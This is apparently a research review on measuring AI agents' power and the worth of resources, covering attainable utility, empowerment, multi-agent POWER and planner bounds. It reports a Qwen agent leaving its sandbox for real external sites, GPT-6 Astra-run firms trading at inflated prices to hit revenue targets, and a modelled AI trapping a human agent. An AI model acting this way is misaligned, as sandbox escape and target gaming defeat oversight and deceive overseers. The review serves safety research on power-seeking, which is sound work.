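These results support using one learned goal as a penalty, but not as a measure of power. If attainable utility rises for a single goal, the agent may have gained options, or it may only have moved closer to what that goal rewards. A researcher can distinguish the two only by checking whether attainable utility also rises for other goals. The SafeLife experiments also left two practical problems open. Some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing, and an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary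 values.

### Replacing attainable utility with other scores

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limitations of AUP. It requires an optimal Q-function for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable. They remove the first limitation by replacing the Q-functions with any functions that assign a number to a state and an action, such as a rule-based safety score or a smaller language model's rating of a proposed action. They also drop the division by the value of doing nothing, because their method adjusts λ during the run.

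Replacing Q-values with a language model's ratings makes the penalty usable where nobody could calculate a Q-function, but the differences no longer measure attainable utility. If the model rates an action three points lower than doing nothing, the agent may have gained power, lost power or just made a mess. A signed sum of such ratings measures power only if each rating estimates how well the agent could now pursue some goal.

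Overman and Bayati used true Q-functions in a gridworld comparison with ordinary AUP. The agent crosses a 10 × 12 grid inhabited by eight species, each with an auxiliary goal that penalises harm to it. Animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent visited 19 squares in 70 winter steps and once waited in place for 33 steps, while an agent with an adjustable λ visited 36 squares. In summer, the agent with fixed λ caused more harm than the agent with adjustable λ, 88 against 61. Any fixed threshold on the signed sum has a similar weakness, because a level that picks out important acquisitions in one phase of a run may flag trivial ones, or miss everything, in another.

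### Empowerment

Empowerment measures an agent's influence over its future without using goals at all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. In a fully observed environment, the sensors register the state. Empowerment over n steps is then

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state n steps later. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the n actions at random. Empowerment is therefore about what the agent could do from a state. Salge and colleagues stress that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum are not the ones the agent follows.

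In a deterministic world, the actions settle the final state completely. The mutual information is then just the uncertainty about the final state, which is greatest when every reachable state is equally likely. Empowerment becomes

Eₙ(s) = log₂(number of states reachable in n steps).

On the 3×3 grid from earlier, an agent in a corner can be in any of 6 squares after two steps, so its two-step empowerment is 2.58 bits. From the centre it can be in any of 9, for 3.17 bits. Both measures are higher at the centre, but they grow differently as options are added. Doubling the number of reachable states always adds one bit of empowerment. For an agent that collects a single uniform reward on arrival, going from 2 to 4 states raises the expected reward by 0.133, while going from 64 to 128 raises it by less than 0.008.

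Empowerment is also more sensitive to noise. Suppose two buttons lead to different rooms. If the buttons always work, the agent has one bit of empowerment. That falls to 0.53 bits if each button leads to the wrong room one time in ten. With uniform rewards, the same noise reduces the value of having the choice by only a fifth, from 0.167 to 0.133.

Empowerment is defined without goals, which causes a more serious problem. An agent that can flip one of 20 light switches per step can produce over a million arrangements of lights in 20 steps. This gives it 20 bits of empowerment, even if no plausible goal depends on the lights, while access to four rooms that matter a great deal gives it only 2 bits.

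*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies a robot that assists a person, and compares the person's empowerment with the probability that they would attain each goal on a list. It proves that a person who can attain many mutually exclusive goals must have a minimum amount of empowerment. For example, being able to attain any one of four such goals with certainty requires at least 2 bits. But empowerment can be arbitrarily high even if the person cannot attain any of the goals. Low empowerment can therefore rule out broad power over outcomes, but high empowerment does not establish it.

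Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated random one-step environments that exclude this kind of irrelevant influence. The measures were correlated there, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

### Two counterexamples and their repair

Turner and colleagues' work on POWER gives two more cases in which empowerment is misleading. In one, empowerment depends on whether the chosen number of steps is odd or even. In a simple version, an agent moves from a hub into one of two side rooms and must return to the hub after every visit. Starting at the hub, it can be in either room after any odd number of steps, so its empowerment is one bit. After any even number of steps it is back at the hub, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment therefore never converges as the horizon grows, whereas POWER with uniform rewards approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, as it does in the partly open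 state.

The other counterexample concerns control over the states an agent passes through. Suppose an agent enters a left or right waiting room and then a left or right final room. In the first building, each waiting room leads only to the final room on its own side, while in the second, each leads to both. In both buildings, the agent can be in either of two rooms after one step and either of two after two steps, so its empowerment is one bit at both horizons. But only in the second building can it choose the waiting room and the final room independently. If the only rewards are 1 in the left waiting room and 1 in the right final room, the agent can collect both in the second building but only one in the first. If each room's reward is instead drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, with no discounting, the agent can expect a total of 1.33 in the second building and 1.23 in the first.

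Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment can be repaired, perhaps by measuring the information that actions carry about the whole trajectory instead of the final state. The second building has four possible trajectories and the first has two, so this measure gives 2 bits and 1 bit respectively. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a similar trajectory-based version. Turner and colleagues still consider POWER better suited to MDPs because its definition uses optimal value.

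Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, handle the choice of horizon differently. They measure influence over the state at a random future time, and the discount rate determines how distant that time tends to be. They also ask when an empowered position helps an agent adapt to a reward it does not yet know. In environments with finitely many states, they prove that empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt if the reward distribution favours no particular direction in the space of possible rewards. If it favours some directions, a highly empowered state may offer no ability to adapt. In continuous environments, empowerment can be unlimited while the benefit is arbitrarily small.

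Realistic goals are rarely spread so evenly. Empowerment is therefore a reasonable first measurement to take in a sandbox when the researcher has no idea what goals an agent might have, but it can't replace a calculation over plausible goals.

### Estimating empowerment from an agent's logs

Ji and colleagues call the measure described so far potential empowerment, because it measures how much influence an agent could have. Effective empowerment is the influence the agent exerts under the policy it follows. A researcher can estimate effective empowerment from logs, without a model of the environment.

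Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, do so for agents that read and write text. Their method, EELMA, works as follows:

1. Record many runs in which the agent receives varied tasks.
2. Take an observation, the action that followed it and a later observation from the same run. The later one is a random number of steps ahead, with shorter gaps more likely.
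3. Convert all three texts into lists of numbers with a language model, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. Train a network to pick out the true later observation from a batch that also contains later observations from other runs. One version of the task gives the network only the current observation, and the other gives it the action as well.
5. Subtract the network's score without the action from its score with the action, and average the differences over the logs.

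The result estimates how many bits of information about the future an action provides beyond those in the current observation. The formula does not use the tasks' rewards or goals.

Song and colleagues first checked EELMA on a small grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment by counting transitions. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the counted values across states was 0.80 to 0.94. They then had a language model reword the observations, so that each state had many descriptions. Counting failed because it treated each wording as a new state. EELMA still worked well on the grid, but in the Tower of Hanoi its mean estimate fell from 0.223 to 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295.

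The larger tests used WebArena, a collection of sandboxed websites, and τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests with software tools. Song and colleagues compared estimated empowerment with average task reward, discounted so that slower successes earned less. For three of the four types of website, the rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94, though each comparison involved only four models. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was 0.39. In τ-bench it was 0.71, from only six data points.

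The exceptions came from behavior that didn't help with the task. On the Reddit-like site, a Qwen model did badly at its tasks but had fairly high empowerment. In about 40% of its runs it left the sandbox for external sites, often the real Reddit, where it reached many pages irrelevant to its task. In τ-bench's retail tasks, smaller models invented invalid tool calls, and EELMA counted the resulting variety of error messages as influence over the environment.

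Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could detect an agent gaining access. They changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password and log in before starting its tasks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information is never negative, so the minus sign reflects error in the approximation. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. WebArena gives no reward for logging in, so EELMA detected a useful gain in access that the task score does not count. But the tasks required the login, so the result is not evidence that the agent sought access it did not need.

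### Why the estimate describes the agent and the environment together

Effective empowerment depends on the agent's policy, so it can change while the environment stays the same. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, although the boxes and disks were as movable as before. A low estimate can therefore mean that the environment offers little to control or that the agent is bad at controlling it.

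In a small environment, a researcher can separate these explanations by also calculating potential empowerment, the maximum the environment allows. The gap between this maximum and the agent's effective empowerment reflects the agent's behavior. Song and colleagues calculated the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the action probabilities until the mutual information stops rising. As they added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the maximum, and their rewards fell too.

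That gap can reflect predictable behavior rather than a lack of skill. The information an action carries can't exceed the uncertainty about which action the agent will take. If an agent always takes a master key when it sees one, an observer who knows the state learns nothing from the action, so the agent's effective empowerment at that step is zero, however many doors the key opens. The estimate can therefore miss the agents that accumulate resources most consistently. A signed change in attainable utility still captures the effect of taking the key, because it compares taking the key with doing nothing, even if the agent would never choose to do nothing.

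## When other agents share the environment

The calculations so far assume that only the tested agent makes choices. In a market or a shared workplace, a resource's value depends on what the other agents do.

Suppose two traders each own a freezer, and exactly one freezer will break tomorrow, with even odds. The trader whose freezer breaks loses 20 unless they can fit a spare part. The shop has one part left, for 4. One trader reaches the shop first and can buy the part now or wait to see whether their freezer breaks.

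| What the others do | Expected cost of waiting | Gain from buying now |
|---|---|---|
| The rival leaves the part in the shop | 2 | −2 |
| The rival buys the part and keeps it | 10 | 6 |
| The rival buys the part and lends it for free | 0 | −4 |
| The rival leaves the part, and the shop cuts the price to 1 overnight | 0.5 | −3.5 |

Buying now can gain 6 or lose 4, even though the part, today's price and the odds are the same in every row. The researcher can't determine whether a reserve is worthwhile here without specifying how the other agents will behave.

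The next state now depends on the rival's action as well as the tested agent's. If the researcher fixes the rival's policy, the rival becomes part of the environment and the earlier methods work again. If the rival's choices depend on past events, the state also has to include whatever the rival remembers.

### The same rules with different neighbours

An agent's power in an environment can depend heavily on what other agents are trained to do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained an assistant to help a user on a 5×5 grid where a bystander had its own goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less effective empowerment than it would have had with an assistant acting at random. In one condition, the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment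 disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts. One trained to infer the user's goal and help with it did so in 96% of the same layouts.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms selling the same product for a year. Each firm started with 500 in cash, paid tax on its cash holdings and left the market if its cash fell below zero. When customers compared three firms' prices, the bankruptcy rate was 87% for firms run by Gemini 3 Flash, 67% for GPT 5.4 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most bankruptcies happened because firms undercut each other until they sold below cost. A large cash reserve is probably wasteful when firms keep prices sustainable, since it only increases a firm's tax, but in a price war it might keep a firm alive until its rivals fail.

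In *CoffeeBench*, a simulated coffee supply chain, a roaster can pay $2,500 for extra capacity. Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) estimate that a roaster with no active rival could earn about $50,800 without the upgrade and $66,900 with it, a net gain of $16,100. If a rival takes half the beans, the roaster has only 3,432 kg to process and already has capacity for 4,500 kg, so the upgrade loses $2,500. The estimates are optimistic because they don't account for whether consumers would buy all that coffee, but the comparison doesn't depend much on this, since weaker demand would only make extra capacity less useful.

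### Freezing one agent and training the other

It's harder to say what a position is worth when the other agent also has an unknown goal. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extend POWER to two agents, H (standing for a human) and A (standing for a powerful AI). Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a pair of goals, one for each agent, from a joint distribution. The two goals can be identical, unrelated or anything in between.
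2. Give A a placeholder policy that picks actions at random, and find H's optimal policy against it.
3. Freeze H's policy and find A's optimal policy against it.
4. Let the two policies play together, and calculate the discounted reward that each agent can expect from every joint state.
5. Convert these values to POWER as for a single agent, and average over many pairs of goals.

For agent H, this gives

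POWER_H(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_H(s) − R_H(s)],

where V_H is the value of H's frozen policy when A follows the policy it learned in step 3. The formula for A has the same form. H learns as if it were alone in nature, and A learns so much faster that H seems to stand still.

A's POWER is an average optimal value because A has the best policy against the H it faces. But H's policy was optimal only against the placeholder, so H's POWER is a lower bound on what it could achieve if it adapted to A.

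### Two agents on a small grid

On a 3×3 grid, two agents can each be in any of nine cells, so there are 81 joint states. For each agent, every joint state had its own random reward between 0 and 1.

When the agents had identical goals, they had identical POWER in every joint state. H had slightly more POWER when A was in the centre and H was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914). A had trained against H's policy, so it could make better use of the central position for both of them.

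When the goals were independent, H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5, so positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". When the agents had identical goals some of the time and independent goals otherwise, the goals had to be identical about 20% of the time for the correlation to reach zero. A different way of mixing the goals could give a different threshold.

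### The maze and the blocked corridor

Harris and Suo then put two agents with independent goals into the maze from the single-agent experiments. The maze has 31 cells, which gives 961 joint states, or 930 if the agents cannot occupy the same cell. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

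For short-sighted agents, forbidding overlap made the conflict slightly milder. Both agents lost options when they stood next to each other, so both had less POWER in those states. H's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640 with A in the corridor cell beside it, but only from 0.653 to 0.651 with A at a junction elsewhere.

For far-sighted agents, the same rule made the conflict worse, because A could now trap H in a dead-end corridor. H had much less POWER in the two cells where A could reach the exit in time to block it, and A had its highest POWER in those same states. This pattern appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9. It surprised Harris and Suo, who noticed it while trying different discount rates and did not publish the full set of results. A researcher who calculates POWER at a single discount rate could easily miss an option like this trap.

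These correlations don't show how large the differences in POWER are, since scaling all the differences up or down leaves a correlation unchanged. They also depend heavily on the choice of goals. Each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions, so A's position mattered to H's reward even when A couldn't get in H's way.

Suppose H looks one step ahead and chooses between two cells. If A can't move, H gets the better of two uniform rewards, which averages 2/3. If A is equally likely to be in either of two cells next, each of H's choices leads to one of two random rewards. H can then only pick the choice with the better average, which gives an expected reward of 0.617. A's freedom to move lowers H's expected reward only because H has preferences about A's position.

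If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and the agents could overlap, neither could affect the other. Each agent's POWER would vary only with its own position, so the correlation across all 961 combinations would be exactly zero. The negative correlations in the top row therefore come from the goals, not from competition for space. The blocked corridor is better evidence of real conflict, because H would lose options there under either kind of goal. But A would probably gain much less from blocking if it didn't care where H was.

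Harris and Suo describe their conclusions as based on "anecdotal examples" rather than a systematic investigation. One agent strictly dominates the other, which makes the method a poor model of two roughly equal opponents. Both agents see the full state, and A knows H's policy exactly. In early tests, H was easier to exploit if it had trained against a deterministic placeholder instead of a random one.

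### POWER when everyone moves at once

Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended POWER to Bayesian games. In these games, each player privately draws a type, which determines its goal, and then all players act at once. A strategy gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every type. Write σ for the strategies of all the players. Player i's POWER is

POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)],

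where f is the expected reward of action a for a player of type t when the others follow σ. The maximum is over actions and the average is over types. POWER is therefore what a player could expect from its best reply, while everyone else's strategy stays fixed.

In some games the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER in these games adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is already a best reply to the others. This is because each player's best reply gets at least as much reward as its current strategy, and the rewards from the current strategies add up to c.

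Chess illustrates this. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, so c is 0. Perfect play would beat either of two beginners, so when they play each other, each has a POWER of about 1 and the total is about 2. As players improve, they leave fewer mistakes to exploit, and the total falls towards 0. Calculating POWER against weak opponents can therefore make a position look much stronger than it would be against good ones.

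Stavrianos also suspects that if all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as if the others did exactly what it wanted. This can't be true for every set of strategies, because if two players earn a reward only when both pull a lever, and neither ever pulls it, each has a POWER of zero. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, looks for a measure of how well players' goals agree, but leaves open how agreement relates to the scarcity of POWER in general. The Bayesian version covers only a single round of simultaneous moves, so it can't yet track resources that players build up over time.

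### Three baselines for two traders

A researcher can assume that the other agents play fixed strategies, respond optimally to the tested agent, or play an equilibrium with it. To compare these options, suppose the two traders now reach the shop together. If both try to buy the part, a coin toss decides who gets it. The table gives the first trader's expected cost.

| | Rival tries to buy | Rival waits |
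|---|---|---|
| **Trader tries to buy** | 7 | 4 |
| **Trader waits** | 10 | 2 |

If the rival tries to buy with probability q, the trader gains 5q − 2 by trying to buy too. The three baselines give very different results:

| Baseline | Gain from trying to buy |
|---|---|
| Fixed rival that always waits | −2 |
| Fixed rival that always tries to buy | 3 |
| Rival that makes its best reply to the trader's policy | −5 |
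| Equilibrium | −2, 0 or 3 |

A rival playing its best reply waits if the trader waits and tries to buy if the trader tries to buy. Trying to buy therefore starts a rush that raises the trader's cost from 2 to 7. The game has three equilibria, in which both wait, both try to buy, or each tries to buy 40% of the time, so assuming equilibrium play does not by itself determine what the part is worth.

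Harris and Suo's method always gives an answer here, but the answer depends on the placeholder. If the placeholder tries to buy half the time, the first trader gains 0.5 by trying to buy, so it learns to do so. The second trader then learns to do the same, and each pays 7. If the placeholder tries to buy only a third of the time, both traders learn to wait and each pays 2.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, fix what each person believes about the others' behaviour before measuring people's power over many goals, partly to avoid having to choose between equilibria. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, calculate an equilibrium by having each agent in turn make its best reply to the others' current behaviour, until nobody changes. Under certain conditions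 this leads to the same result from any starting point. The two traders do not meet such conditions, since they keep doing whatever they both start with, whether that is waiting or trying to buy.

The right baseline for judging a particular test run uses the opponents from that run, with their policies fixed. Opponents with fixed policies can still react to the tested agent. In *CoffeeBench*, one background model runs the other five firms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 offered farmers an average of 15% less than they asked, and the farmers' asking prices fell furthest in its runs. Replaying those prices for an agent that bargains less would underestimate how much cash that agent needs, so the researcher should run the background model again instead.

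The best-reply baseline suits rivals that can learn the tested agent's habits. In a market where everyone has had time to adapt, an equilibrium is a suitable baseline. If there are several equilibria, the report should give the result for each.

### From positions to goods

Fixing one agent's policy before solving for the other works just as well in a simulated market. The correlations from the grids do not apply there, because those experiments concern positions. Nothing on the grids runs out or passes from one agent to another, and a cell is free again as soon as an agent leaves it. In a market, a trader who buys the last spare part leaves none for the others, unless it later lends or sells the part.

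What an agent can buy with its money also depends on its rivals. In *Market-Bench* (2026), firms bid for stock within their budgets and the highest bidders win. A firm with 100 in cash can outbid a rival with 80 for a single item, but not a rival that bids 120. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studies a version of the vending simulation in which several agents, typically four, compete for the same customers. The agents can see each other's prices and stock, and can give each other money or products. An agent might need no reserve if a rival would lend to it, or a larger reserve if rivals are about to cut their prices. To calculate a reserve's worth, the researcher has to include the rivals' cash and stock in the state as well as the agent's own.

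Rivals can also make goods useful for reasons unrelated to customers. Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, they sold each other coffee at inflated prices in all three runs, and in one run each booked $30,000 for 30 kg. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the rival, the roasters made no such trades. Whether the same stock could meet the whole target or only a small part of it therefore depended on which model ran the rival.

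## Planner baselines: bounding the worth of a resource without an exact solution

Value iteration has to store a value for every state, which is impossible in most markets. A shop that stocks up to 50 units of each of 20 products has more than 10³⁴ possible inventories, before counting cash, prices or rivals' stock. *Business Arena* (2026), which tests language-model agents in a simulated marketplace, notes that real markets also contain hidden state and have no single correct course of action to compare an agent with. Agents are easier to evaluate in simplified markets, but those markets leave out much of what makes business difficult.

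A researcher who can't calculate the optimal value can instead use a planner baseline, which is the score of a search algorithm, a trained policy or a scripted policy. Scores with and without a resource, together with upper bounds on what any planner could score, give a range for the resource's worth.

### Planners that can stand in for the best policy

A tree search tries out possible futures before each action. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (Jiang, Al-Kanj and Powell, 2017) describes the standard version, Monte Carlo tree search, as four repeated steps. The planner follows promising branches of the tree built so far, adds a new branch, plays out the rest of the run with a simple default policy, and uses the result to update its estimates for the choices along that path. When its time runs out, it takes the action that looks best.

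A policy trained by reinforcement learning takes little compute to run because the training is done in advance. But the researcher has to retrain it for each goal and each version of the sandbox, and a training run can fail for reasons unrelated to the resource.

The simplest baseline is a pair of scripted policies that differ only in whether they accumulate. In the kiosk, always saving and never saving are the only two policies, so comparing them gives the exact answer. In a larger sandbox, a pair of scripts tests only one way of accumulating, and a reserve of a different size might do better. The accumulating script also has to give something up to acquire the resource, so the comparison estimates the value of being able to acquire it, not of already having it.

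A planner's score should come from fresh runs of the finished policy, because a search's own estimate for its chosen action tends to be too high. That estimate is the highest of several noisy averages. If ten actions are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest will be about 1.5 too high on average. The search must also draw new random numbers each time it simulates an action. If it simulates actions in an exact copy of the sandbox, including the state of the random-number generator, the results will reveal tonight's breakdowns before it chooses, and it may score better than any real agent could.

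### One paired comparison

Suppose an agent runs a delivery firm with two vans and aims to deliver as many parcels as possible in a month. Orders arrive and vans break down at random. The resource is a spare van. The researcher builds two versions of the sandbox that differ only in this resource. In one, the firm starts with the spare van, and in the other it has no spare and can't get one.

The planner prepares a separate policy for each version, because a policy that relies on the spare van would do needlessly badly without it. The researcher then runs both policies on the same random seeds, so that both firms face the same orders and breakdowns. The table gives invented results.

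| Seed | Parcels with the spare van | Parcels without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 131 | 19 |
| 2 | 92 | 66 | 26 |
| 3 | 121 | 100 | 21 |
| 4 | 134 | 110 | 24 |
| 5 | 93 | 73 | 20 |
| Average | 118 | 96 | 22 |

The average difference is 22 parcels, with a standard error of 1.3. Some months are much busier than others, but this affects both firms equally and cancels out of the difference. With different seeds for the two versions, the standard error would be about 16.5, and bringing it down to 1.3 would take about 160 times as many runs.

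Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee that the two firms face the same events, because most simulations take all their random numbers from a single sequence. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) explains that once one run uses a number that the other doesn't, every later chance event can differ. In the delivery firm, checking whether the spare van has broken down would use an extra number on the first day and shift all the rest. The average difference would still be correct over many runs, but the pairing would no longer remove much noise.

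*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) solves this by tying each random number to an event instead of to its position in the sequence. The number that determines whether van 2 breaks down on day 14 is then the same in both runs, whatever else has happened.

### A precise answer to a different question

The 22 parcels are a good estimate of the difference between two particular policies, but the van's worth is the difference between the best possible policies with and without it. Simulating any feasible policy gives only a lower bound on the optimal value (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010, *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*). Perhaps a better planner could deliver 118 parcels without the spare van, in which case the van might be worth nothing. Or perhaps a better planner could deliver 150 with it, which could make it worth 54. Running more seeds can't settle this,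 because it only gives more precise scores for the same two policies.

The comparison may also be biased against the resource, because a resource adds actions. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence from wildfire management that tree search can be quite sensitive to the number of actions. Given the same computing time, the planner with the spare van has more choices to examine at each step, so it can't search as far ahead. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating an upper bound on the value of untried actions and ignoring those that can't beat the best action found so far. In a simulation of a ride-sharing driver, based on 7,000 trips in New Jersey, their search built deeper trees than the standard method and was less sensitive to the number of actions.

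Even a sophisticated planner can fall short of the optimum. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), language-model agents choose order sizes and routes while six hidden factors change. The reference planner tracks the probability of each state of these factors, samples about 200 possible futures, tests a small set of actions against all of them and chooses the cheapest. Some agents beat this planner on some seeds, and even the simple policy used as the lower reference beat it on one seed in fifty. *STOCKTAKE* therefore calls the planner "a fair reference rather than an optimum".

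Some reference policies use facts that the agent can't observe. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on running a simulated supermarket for 180 days and compared them with a "privileged oracle" policy, which finished with a net worth of about 131,500, far more than the best language-model run. The score of a policy with such privileged information is not a lower bound on what the agent could achieve, and it is an upper bound only if the policy makes the best possible use of that information. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy in *Vending-Bench 2* would earn $63,000 a year. That figure is not strictly a bound in either direction, because it is an estimate and a better strategy may exist.

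### Letting the planner see the future

A researcher can get an upper bound by solving an easier version of the problem. Brown and colleagues do this with information relaxation, which gives the planner the outcomes of some or all future chance events before it acts. This planner can still follow any policy available to an ordinary planner, so its best result is at least as good.

With complete foresight, the calculation has three steps:

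1. Draw a full list of chance events for one run, such as every order and breakdown in a month.
2. Find the sequence of actions that earns the most reward given that list.
3. Repeat with new lists and average the results.

The second step involves no uncertainty, so it is often much easier than the original problem. In their review *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, Brown and Smith (2022) recommend running an ordinary policy on the same lists, so that one simulation gives both bounds.

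In the kiosk with the breakable freezer, an agent that foresees breakdowns saves only on the mornings before them. It pays out 10 on nine mornings in ten and 2 on the tenth, an average of 9.2, and the kiosk never shuts. The upper bound at γ = 0.9 is therefore 9.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 92, about 8% above the true optimal value of 84.8.

### Charging for foresight

Foresight can make the bound far too generous. Brown and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a penalty when the planner benefits from information it shouldn't have. The bound becomes

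V* ≤ E[max(reward − penalty)],

where the maximum is over sequences of actions and the average is over lists of chance events. The only requirement is that the penalty must not be positive on average for any policy without foresight. Such a policy then scores at least as well after the penalty as before, and the planner with foresight can do at least as well as that.

A penalty that meets this requirement uses a rough guess at the value of each state. The penalty for each action is the guessed value of the state that follows minus the average guessed value of the states that could have followed. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) describes this difference as the one-step value of future information. The difference averages zero for a planner without foresight, so the bound is valid however bad the guess is.

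Suppose the researcher guesses that the kiosk is worth 20 when open, with or without a reserve, and 0 when shut. An agent that has no reserve and doesn't save has a 0.9 chance of being open tomorrow, so tomorrow's state is worth 18 on average. If the agent skips saving because it knows the freezer will hold, tomorrow's state is worth 20, which is 2 above the average. Multiplying this difference by the discount factor of 0.9 gives a penalty of 1.8. Putting off the 8 for a day gains only 0.8, so the agent does better to save at once, as it would without foresight.

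If the agent knowingly lets the kiosk shut, it receives a credit of 16.2, but shutting is then worthwhile only when at least seven breakdowns in a row are coming, which almost never happens. The upper bound falls from 92 to 84.8, which is correct to one decimal place even though the guess of 20 was only a quarter of the true value.

Brown and Smith test the method on a five-period inventory problem small enough to solve exactly. Each unit costs 2 to order, unsold stock costs money to hold, and unmet demand costs more. Because these are costs, foresight gives a lower bound rather than an upper bound. The results below are for widely varying demand.

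| Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Exact solution | 607 |
| Foresight with a penalty | 600 |
| Foresight with the same penalty, and orders may be negative | 539 |
| Foresight without a penalty | 248 |

With free foresight, the planner orders exactly what customers will want, so it needs no buffer stock. Expected demand is 124 units, so it spends 248 on average. When demand varies less, the exact cost drops to 294, but the cost with free foresight stays at 248. The penalty in this example replaces each period's actual holding or shortage cost with its average over that period's demand, which removes most of the advantage of knowing the demand.

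Foresight can replace a reserve, so comparing planners with free foresight can understate what a reserve is worth. Two such planners, one with a warehouse for unsold stock and one without, would both spend 248, and the warehouse would appear useless. The difference between two upper bounds on reward is therefore no more reliable than the difference between two lower bounds. In the kiosk where the agent can save, starting with a reserve is worth 8, but the upper bounds without a penalty differ by only 4.2.

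### A range for the worth of the van

Suppose the researcher calculates upper bounds for the delivery firm by finding the best routes for each simulated month with all orders and breakdowns known in advance. L denotes a lower bound and U an upper bound.

| | L, from the planner | U, from foresight |
|---|---|---|
| With the spare van | 118 | 131 |
| Without it | 96 | 110 |

The van's worth is smallest if the best policy with it delivers only 118 parcels and the best policy without it delivers 110. It is largest if these figures are 131 and 96. So

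L(with) − U(without) ≤ worth ≤ U(with) − L(without),

which puts the worth between 8 and 35 parcels. The van certainly helps, since no policy without it can average 118. If the firm has one chance to get it, at the start of the month, doing so pays if it costs fewer than 8 parcels' worth of deliveries and doesn't pay if it costs more than 35. Between those figures, the bounds leave the question open.

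The range is wide even though both policies are good. Jiang, El Shar and Lai (2018) note in *Benchmarking & Information Relaxation* that a policy scoring 80% of an upper bound must score at least 80% of the optimum. By this rule, the planner achieves at least 90% of the optimum with the van and 87% without it. But the van's worth is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest uncertainty about each makes the top of the range more than four times the bottom. If a penalty lowered the upper bounds to 122 and 99, the range would narrow to between 19 and 26.

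Better policies also narrow the gap, and the foresight calculation can suggest them. In an inventory problem where demand could suddenly fall, Brown and colleagues noticed that the planner with foresight ordered less just before a fall, while their simple policy kept ordering too much. They improved the policy by making it account for possible drops in demand.

If the firm can leave the spare van in the yard at no cost, any policy that works without the van also works with it. The van's worth therefore can't be negative, so a range of −5 to 20 narrows to 0 to 20. If the planner scores 96 without the van and 90 with it, the best possible score with the van is still at least 96, and the planner needs improving.

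All four bounds are averages over a sample of months, so each end of the range needs a standard error. The range applies to only one goal. To cover a distribution of goals, the researcher can repeat the calculation for a sample of goals and average the lower ends and the upper ends separately.

### When foresight isn't enough

Foresight gives a valid upper bound only if the planner finds the best sequence of actions for each list of events. If a route planner returns a good route instead of the best one, the average may be lower than the optimal value.

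One remedy is to relax physical rules as well. In the inventory problem, for example, negative orders let the planner return stock for a full refund, which makes the calculation simple enough to do without simulation. For the delivery firm, the researcher could let vans start each trip from wherever they are needed. Brown and Smith show that a relaxed model of this kind can also supply the value estimates for a penalty. Foresight with that penalty gives a bound at least as tight as the one from the relaxed model alone.

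Brown and Smith's framework also requires chance events that don't depend on the agent's actions. A customer's reply to a price offer depends on the offer, but the researcher can draw a random number for each customer in advance and determine the reply from that number and the offer. Different ways of doing this can give different bounds.

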